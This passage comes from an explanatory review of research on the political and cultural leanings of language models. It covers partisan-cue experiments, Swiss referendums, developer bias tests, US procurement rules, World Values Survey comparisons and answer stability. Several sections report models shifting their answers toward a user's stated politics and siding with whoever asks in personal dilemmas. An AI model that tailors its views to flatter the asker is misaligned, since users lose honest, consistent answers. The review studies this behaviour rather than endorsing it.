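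Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models with the strongest left lean by default moved furthest for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign of accommodation, because a model with a settled left-wing ideology should resist a conservative cue. They acknowledge that a ceiling effect predicts the same correlation. That might be enough to explain it, since models that started further left have further to go if the conservative's sentence brings them all to roughly the same place. The correlation also falls just short of the 0.81 needed for significance at the usual threshold with only six models.

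It's also possible that the models simply lean left for anyone who hasn't revealed their politics. In another follow-up, which supports this, the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree with a survey that came in the mail, or a student doing civics homework. If the default answers were tailored to a liberal academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different ones. But the average distance from Democrats' answers grew by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and it shrank by 0.008 for the student. For the conservative Republican, it grew by 0.469 on the same questions. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since its answers shifted about a fifth as far for the ordinary American as for the conservative.

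The models also rated the unnamed asker's ideology at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). That is almost exactly the middle, so they described the asker as a centrist who wanted Democratic answers. Perhaps they treated the Democratic answer as correct and assumed that a researcher would want the correct answer. Each model gave its guess about the asker and its own answer in the same reply, so the test can't show whether the guess shaped the answer or the answer shaped the guess.

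Another complication is that a model might read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one, which would make the experiment partly a test of steering by prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. However, they also tried describing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This description doesn't tell the model to write like a conservative, yet it still moved the answers to the right, by a smaller amount.

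The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that models answer differently when a user says they are conservative, but much weaker evidence that the default lean comes from a guess about the auditor. These models tend to give answers closer to Democrats' views when the user doesn't mention politics, and a single score for each model describes only those answers. When the user says they are a conservative Republican, the answers are mostly closer to Republicans' views.

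### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

The lean can also change with the kind of question. Switzerland is a good place to test this because its citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year. Barmettler first gave 66 models Smartvote, an online questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members elected to the lower house of parliament in 2023. The models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The lean was fairly mild, since on a map of the parliamentarians' answers the average model was nearest to two more central parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre.

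Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked for a Yes or a No. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. Of the other eight, five agreed most with the Centre's recommendations. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it would take in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

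Grok 4.20 voted Yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, while the other models voted Yes on close to half. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative vote. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. This looks like a bias against change, which a left–right score would miss or misrepresent.

Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when given a specific bill and its costs. The design doesn't support this very well. Smartvote's questions are already specific (one is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month), and they came with arguments for and against. The main referendum test supplied only a short summary, and adding the official arguments changed few votes. The two tests also cover different issues, and Smartvote has four graded answer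 options while the referendum test has two. Barmettler points out that collapsing four options into two can't by itself move the peak from the left to the centre, but a different set of issues could.

The models may also have memorized some results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorization can't explain the closeness to centrist parties, because a referendum's outcome doesn't determine which party a vote matches. But a model that always voted with the winners would agree with each party exactly as often as that party won, so memorization would make a model look centrist if centrist parties win most often. Barmettler also checked referendums held after a model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the outcome. Agreement fell from 80% to 75% for Command A and from 75% to 62.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, but there were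 only eight later votes for each.

Some models voted differently across Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Llama voted Yes on 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian.

### Role-play and the case of Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also stood out in a test that used longer interactions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as surveillance cameras and the minimum wage, each with four stages that pushed the model towards a decision. Three judge models, two of which were also being tested, graded every reply on ten traits, and the grades combined into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

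Seven of the models scored between 25 and 39, and Grok 4.1 scored −7.8. Grok's score varied so much between scenarios that this average wasn't significantly different from zero. The paper also gives Grok's score as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, so the direction is more trustworthy than the size.

To check their judges, Khetan and Khetan had them grade a deliberately balanced reply. It scored 15.5, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. One likely reason is that "nuanced pragmatism" counts as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so a reply that weighs both sides earns points for the left. Measured from the balanced reply, Grok is about 23 points to the right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 9 points to the left, and Llama, the most left-leaning model, is about 23 points to the left.

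Style explains part of Grok's score, since it had the highest grade for moral certainty, but its positions also differed. It opposed a $25 minimum wage, a carbon tax and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, while GPT-5.4-mini supported all three. The models largely agreed on some subjects. All eight would let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

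The pressure made the models more decisive but, on average, barely changed their political lean. Their average commitment to a position was 3.1 out of 5 when they answered a direct question and 4.5 during the role-play. The average political score moved by less than one point from the first stage to the last, though Grok's moved 8.4 points to the right. This complements the experiment with the conservative asker because the models were pressed to take a side, but not a particular one.

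So Grok is on the right in role-play. In Barmettler's questionnaire, though, it was part of the same centre-left cluster as the other models, and in the referendums it opposed nearly everything. (These were different versions of Grok, which may account for some of the difference.)

### How developers define neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. The tests measure how a model treats users and arguments, not whether its opinions match the public's.

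OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

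Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. From a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased.

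OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that their models moved much more for a conservative. Both findings can be true because OpenAI measured departure from a balanced answer, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from the model's default. A model that leans left by default could readily amplify a liberal's anger and also have to move a long way to agree with a conservative.

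Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains opposing requests on one topic, such as persuasive essays for the Democratic and the Republican healthcare policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and helpful. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. As a grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar Anthropic test. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) and GPT-5 and Gemini with none, which may have favoured Claude.

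Three of these models were also in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of Anthropic's pairs, yet its default answers were closer to Democrats' on at least 70% of the partisan poll questions. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the Democratic option when it has to choose one in a survey. Llama 4 Maverick had the most centrist Political Compass score of the six models, at −0.42, but the worst even-handedness score of any model that Anthropic tested. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

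A news report by 商傳媒, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), describes a *Washington Post* analysis of newer models' responses on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides 47% of the time, gave only a left-leaning view 43% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view.

### How the US government defines it

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its "truth-seeking" condition requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" condition requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may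 not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The only dogma the order names is DEI, which the administration opposes. Its account of DEI includes "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) similarly said that the order defines bias in a way that favours the government's own positions. The rule about developers is also a weak test of political lean, because it concerns what they intend and disclose. A company whose model accidentally picked up a left lean from its training data could argue that it had complied.

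In December 2025, the budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts must require compliance. At a minimum, a vendor supplies its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's example is a test with pairs of political prompts, similar to Anthropic's. The memo sets no minimum score for models. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

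The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the draft relied on vague standards and that models' probabilistic answers can't be perfectly accurate, according to 商傳媒. The alliance wanted the clause to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections to a revised draft, including to the unbiased AI principles.

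The agency issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation from the normal purchasing rules, so contracting officers could use it immediately, before any formal rulemaking. It had incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The budget office's memo had exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

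## Which countries and cultures the answers resemble

American agencies can define neutrality in terms of American disputes, but people in India, Nigeria and Japan use the same models. Comparing models with whole countries rather than parties covers a wider range of opinion and adds subjects that are barely political, such as how important God is and whether most people can be trusted.

### Which humans?

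In 2023, OpenAI said GPT-4 performed at a human level on some professional and academic tests, and some social scientists suggested that models could replace human participants in research. Atari, Xue and colleagues responded in *Which Humans?* (2023) that "human" is a poor standard of comparison because people's psychology varies so much between societies. Their co-author Henrich had helped to introduce the term WEIRD.

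Researchers put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national survey collects. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of countries that included Canada, Australia, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

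For their main analysis, they gave each nation a similarity score by correlating GPT's answers with the nation's average answers across all the variables. They then compared these scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The more culturally distant a nation was from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that nation's, with a correlation of −0.70.

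Similarity was at least as closely related to wealth. Its correlation was 0.85 with both income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the UN's Human Development Index, and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. So it would be as accurate to say that GPT answered like people in rich countries as that it answered like Americans. Rich countries tend to be culturally closer to the United States and to have more people online, so these correlations can't show whether wealth, culture or internet use matters most. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models also reproduced internet users' attitudes to health better than other people's. That suggests being online matters in itself, although the models also did better with educated and well-off people, who are more likely to be online.

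Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier among all the human populations, which people often leave out when they cite the paper for its finding that GPT is WEIRD. The researchers reduced the survey to components, each a weighted combination of questions whose answers tend to vary together. On the first two components, which account for 34.3% of the variance, GPT was near the WEIRD countries, but on the third and fourth it stood apart from the human populations. WEIRD societies were the closest to GPT, but they were not very close. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 newer models with World Values Survey respondents and similarly found that most of the models were far from even the nearest country.

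One likely reason is that a country's score is an average over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a country's people say that homosexuality is always justifiable (10 on a ten-point scale) and 40% say that it never is (1). The country's average is 6.4. A model that gives the majority's answer every time scores 10, which is more extreme than the country's average. If it does this on many questions, it can fall outside the range of all countries even though many people would give each individual answer.

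Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two psychological tasks that don't ask about values. In the first, participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies are more likely than others to pair words by abstract category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo). GPT answered 20 of these puzzles 1,100 times. Of 31 populations, those whose averages were closest to GPT's were the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

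In the second task, people complete sentences that begin "I am". Those in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT had to list ten ways in which "an average person" might identify themselves, and it mostly gave personal characteristics. The human participants described themselves but GPT described someone else, so the result is evidence about how GPT represents people in general. GPT may also have interpreted "an average person" as an average English speaker because the request was in English.

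### Answering for a named country

Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model their 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The South American matches, along with Uruguay's place next to the United States in the earlier study, suggest that "Western" is only a rough label for the pattern. Most of the model's training text was in English, and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Anthropic had also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but these evidently didn't remove the skew.

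In the second experiment, researchers asked the model how someone from each of six countries would respond. Its answers became most similar to those of people from the country named in the prompt, so steering by prompt worked very well on this measure.

But the model's answers for Russia included the caricature described earlier, which greatly overstated Russians' disapproval of sex between unmarried adults. Its written answer cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little text about some countries to learn more than superficial associations.

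A model's answers can become more similar to a country's on average while caricaturing the people who live there. Suppose 60% of a country's people disapprove of something, and a model disapproves 1% of the time by default but 95% of the time when asked to answer as someone from that country. Its error falls from 59 points to 35, yet only 5% of its answers now reflect the 40% of people who don't disapprove. A rise in similarity therefore shows that the model's answers moved in the right direction, but gives little indication of whether they moved too far.

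### The cultural map

Many comparisons since then have used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces a society's values to two numbers. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, and the vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Each country's position depends on ten items from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows the answers that move a country left or down, based on *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) and the question wordings in *Inglehart's values*.

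| End of the axis | Typical answers |
|---|---|
| Survival (left) | Not very happy; careful about trusting people; wouldn't sign a petition; thinks homosexuality is never justifiable; puts security before self-expression |
| Traditional (bottom) | God is very important; abortion is never justifiable; very proud of their nationality; greater respect for authority would be good; children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination |

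To build the map, researchers first standardize the answers so that a ten-point question doesn't count for more than a two-point one. Principal component analysis then finds two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. The researchers rotate these so that each sum depends mainly on its own set of questions, and average the results within each country, as *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A last step stretches and shifts the two scores to fit the published chart:

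x = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A language model can answer the same ten questions, and the same weights then give it a position among the countries.

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) charts the cultural values of 107 countries and territories alongside those of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The chart appears in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. All five models were close to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

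Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European and Chinese developers and one Saudi-Chinese project. The ten models they could place, including four from China, were all in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o's position was (3.66, 0.18), close to the average of (3.35, 0.50) for the OpenAI models in the original study.

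Scores on the vertical axis were much less consistent, with six of the ten models on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba scored 3.77 and 3.96, too high to fit on the researchers' chart, while GPT-4o-mini scored −1.72. The positions are noisy, so one model's position is weak evidence, but on this evidence only the lean towards self-expression is general. Most of these models are also small or old. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest, had a horizontal score of 1.28, much closer to the middle than GPT-4o's.

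The two models that Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place had refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT declined the question on national pride. AceGPT was the only model in the test built for Arabic speakers, so the map omits the model that was perhaps most likely to differ from the pattern.

These positions also don't quite come from default answers, because Nguyen and Ahmad followed the original study in telling each model that it was a human being, in wordings such as "an average" or "a typical" person. A model could end up near Protestant Europe because its own answers lean that way, or because it predicts that the average human's do. The second would be a factual mistake about the world's population, like the one GPT seemed to make in the "I am" task.

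The map also has only two dimensions, so it can't show every way a model is unusual. The GPT model that Atari and colleagues tested looked fairly ordinary on the first two components of a much larger set of questions but stood out on the next two. A dot among the Nordic countries would mean that a model's answers to ten questions, when reduced to two numbers, are similar to Nordic answers.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the values of 40 countries across four waves of the World Values Survey. The models located countries on the map well but were unreliable about how the countries had moved over time. So if a current model's own answers lean towards self-expression, the main reason is unlikely to be that it lacks information about how other societies answer these ten questions.

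### Chinese models and American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people, as they should if models simply took on the values of the country where their developers work. They tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

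Each model answered two questionnaires 20 times each. One has 36 statements about moral concerns, such as whether children should learn to be loyal to their country. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable people find acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism. The researchers had answers to the first from about 500 people in each country, and to the second from more than 2,300.

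They standardized the ratings within each person and each model, so that a habit of rating everything high made no difference. Then they measured the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's. With ratings standardized this way, cosine similarity is the same as an ordinary correlation, so 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation.

All the models were more similar to the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, the average difference in similarity was about 0.30. The country where a model was made had a statistically significant effect, but a tiny one. The researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, they found no significant effect of the model's origin. (Five models refused some of the World Values Survey questions every time, so this part of the analysis leaves them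 out.)

The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence than the World Values Survey because even the average answers of its Chinese participants were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of other individual Chinese people. The Chinese participants may have disagreed with each other more than the Americans did, which would make almost any set of answers match them less well. But Haslett and colleagues found that the gap in similarity was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average, so this disagreement can't be the whole explanation. The World Values Survey questions don't have this problem, because there the Chinese average matched Chinese people better.

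The models and the Americans both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and illicitly taking government benefits as less justifiable. Removing any one of these four questions narrowed the gap by only about 6 to 10%, so the result doesn't depend on a single topic. On the moral questionnaire, the biggest difference was on statements about caring for others and avoiding harm. Americans and models rated these higher than any others, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings.

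Another study seems to contradict this. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues found that models reflect their creators' ideology, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, then had each model rate how positively its own description portrayed the person. They labelled the figures with concepts such as human rights or market regulation to see which kinds of people each model favoured.

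Western models were generally more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models were more positive about people associated with state stability, economic control and support for China, and more critical of dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries tended to favour supporters of free markets. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures while Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, and Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally oriented than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

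Both results can be true because Haslett and colleagues compared models with two populations, mostly on matters of private conduct, while Buyl and colleagues compared models with each other on how they portray public figures. A Chinese model can describe a dissident less warmly than GPT-4 does and still agree with most Americans about hitting children. It can also be closer to Chinese opinion than an American model is while remaining closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, as the small shift from 0.32 to 0.29 illustrates.

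Developers also have more reason to control some answers than others. The Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values, and a flattering description of a dissident would presumably cause a company more trouble than a tolerant view of casual sex. I expect national differences to be largest on the topics that governments pay attention to.

Neither study shows that developers intended these leanings. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey the creators, and De Bie, one of the researchers, compares the models with the creators' commonly perceived views. A model that was simply trained on more Chinese news might describe dissidents the same way. De Bie also says that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

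### When the question is in another language

A person in Moscow will probably write to a chatbot in Russian, so it matters whether the language alone brings the answers closer to Russian opinion. In their third experiment, Durmus and colleagues had the model translate their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations. The answers didn't become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, the model's answers were closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

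The newer models that Haslett and colleagues tested gave answers closer to Chinese people's when prompted in Chinese or told they were Chinese, but the answers still resembled Americans' more. On the World Values Survey questions, the study's estimates imply that switching from English to Chinese narrows this gap in resemblance from about 0.34 to 0.26. Telling a model that it is Chinese rather than American has nearly the same effect, and doing both would still leave a gap of about 0.2.

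Other researchers have tested only whether answers change with the language of the prompt, and they have found clear effects. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models read the same description of a friend's troubles in English and in Chinese. In English they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist, and an earlier study had found a similar pattern in people. Dolan mentions research from the MIT Sloan School of Management in which responses to Chinese prompts focused more on relationships and context, while responses to English prompts were more individualistic and analytical. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model often leaned differently in Chinese and in English.

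A Russian study found that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does, according to Герцен, in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*. The study also found that GigaChat and YandexGPT, which their developers align within Russia, reproduce the Russian context more accurately.

These findings are compatible if using a country's language changes a model's answers without making them representative of people there. A model's answers may be somewhat less individualistic in Chinese and still be more individualistic than those of most people in China.

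### Advice on personal dilemmas

Few people ask a chatbot to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10, but many ask what to do about an unhappy marriage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten such dilemmas. In one, a student hates the degree their parents chose and paid for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their parents are ageing at home. Each prompt ended by asking what the person should do.

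The prompts were in English or in the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Replies to the English prompts that named no country served as the American baseline and averaged 4.23. The table gives the averages for the other nine countries.

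| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
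| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Advice for Indians was roughly balanced on this scale, and advice for everyone else was on the individualist side. Naming the country usually made the advice more collectivist, by about half a point for Mexico and China and hardly at all for Russia. Using the local language without naming the country made little difference in most cases, with the exception of Hindi, which lowered the score by more than a point.

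The effect of the prompt's language also varied by model, so there is no general rule about how a local language changes advice. When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points) and Gemini's slightly more individualist (also by 0.14). GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

The scoring models were given each person's country, which could have biased their scores. This probably made little difference, at least for Nigeria, because the Nigerian prompts that named no country were identical to the American ones and the scores were close, at 4.17 and 4.23.

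A bigger problem is that the person asking usually makes clear what they want, although Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as symmetric. The student feels "suffocated", and a newly married woman says she doesn't want to give up her career. A reply that takes the asker's side will generally count as individualist, so the high scores may partly reflect the models' habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. A friend in Lagos or Seoul might take the asker's side too.

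The paper's main result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a reversed one in Japan. This result isn't reliable, because most of the survey questions the paper uses to measure local values are about something else. The paper uses question 75 to measure attitudes to gender roles, but in the World Values Survey's questionnaire that question is about confidence in universities. Question 45, which it uses for attitudes to divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The question it uses for obedience is about whether men make better business executives, and the one for deference to authority is about confidence in the government. Only the question on religion matches its label. The scores in the table don't depend on these benchmarks, so they still show how the advice varied, but not how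 far the advice was from what people in each country believe.

It isn't obvious whether advice for a particular country should match what people there would do themselves or what they think the norm requires. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared the two in five countries. In Brazil, 42.1% of answers about people's own choices allowed for personal preference, compared with 30.0% of answers about the norm, so a model that learned Brazilian norms would give stricter advice than many Brazilians would follow. In South Africa, the norm left more room for preference, at 41.1% of answers compared with 33.9% for people's own choices. The United States had a small gap in the same direction as South Africa. The countries' usual ratings for individualism didn't predict these gaps.

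## Whether a model's survey answers are stable enough to interpret

If a woman tells a pollster that abortion should be legal, she will probably give the same answer when the question is worded slightly differently. Her views on related subjects, what she writes online, and how she votes will mostly fit that answer too. People are often less consistent than this, but if nothing else about her agreed with the answer, it would make little sense to call it her opinion. A model's answer should likewise stay the same when the question is reworded, fit its answers to related questions, and show up in what it writes and chooses before we call it the model's opinion.

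### Option order and answer format

A model can favour a particular answer letter regardless of the question's content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this by shuffling the options of the census questions. Across all the orders, a model that responds only to content picks each letter equally often. A model that picks A 80% of the time when there are two options has an "A-bias" of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Every model had substantial A-bias, with or without post-training, even when A wasn't first in the list. GPT-2's answers could suggest a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on the order of the two options.

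Most of those models were small or old, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that stronger ones also react to layout. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had compiled. Reversing the four options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, significantly changed the models' answers, and so did asking for the full text of the answer instead of its number. The average effect was often larger than the standard deviation they give for differences between 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring options.

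Two researchers who lay out the same questions differently could therefore disagree about which country a model most resembles. People also react to the order of options. Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same changes would cause in human respondents, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than people.

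Researchers can easily correct for option order by asking a question with the options in every order and averaging the results. They can't fully correct for wording this way, because there is no complete list of ways to word a question.

### Rewording the question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave two models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test with ten nearly identical introductions, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". GPT-3.5's economic and social scores were (−1.5, −1.9) with one introduction and (−3.2, −4.4) with another. Mistral 7B's moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's on 14. GPT-3.5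 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten introductions.

Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know when this kind of variation is large enough to hide the differences between models. For each of their 12 models and each of the ten cultural-map questions, they calculated

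noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. They found the first by asking the same question ten times, and the second by using 30 different instructions. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent. The last spread is how much the 12 models' average answers differ.

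Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rated the importance of God on a ten-point scale. Its answers had a spread of 1.62 across repeats and 1.52 across wordings, while the average answers of the different models had a spread of 1.90. The first two spreads add up to 1.65 times the third, so a single answer from Gemma is a poor guide to whether it differs from the typical model on this question.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model isn't necessarily more stable. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for the Arabic model AceGPT on abortion, but it is based on only five usable repeats and nine usable wordings.

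This test is deliberately strict because adding the two sources of noise assumes they combine in the worst way. If they are independent, the usual calculation takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma's ratio to 1.17. Published map positions also average over several wordings, which cancels some of the random noise.

A bigger problem is that the "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose 12 models all rate homosexuality 9 or 10 out of 10, while national averages run from 2 to 9. A small variation in one model's answers could push its ratio above 1, even though all its answers are at the tolerant end. A high ratio means that the model is hard to tell apart from other models, but its answers may still be easy to distinguish from Pakistan's average. Models tend to answer these questions similarly, so the ratio probably makes their answers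 look less informative about culture than they are.

Averaging doesn't remove an effect that shifts all the answers in the same direction, as tone did. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. A researcher's arbitrary choice of a friendly tone could therefore change which countries one model appears closest to while barely moving another.

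### Refusals

Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, partly because AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the standard wording. The substitute was the noisiest question in the set, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the standard wording, the median fell to 0.95 and AceGPT's refusals came back. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can thus make the answers noisier, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

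Nguyen and Ahmad excluded cases where a model always refused to answer, because counting those identical refusals as answers would make the model look perfectly stable. Excluding them is better than counting them, but it removes useful questions, since the models refused sensitive ones that separate countries especially well. As developers train models to avoid taking sides, surveys will tend to measure them on the milder questions they still answer.

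### Whether the answers fit together

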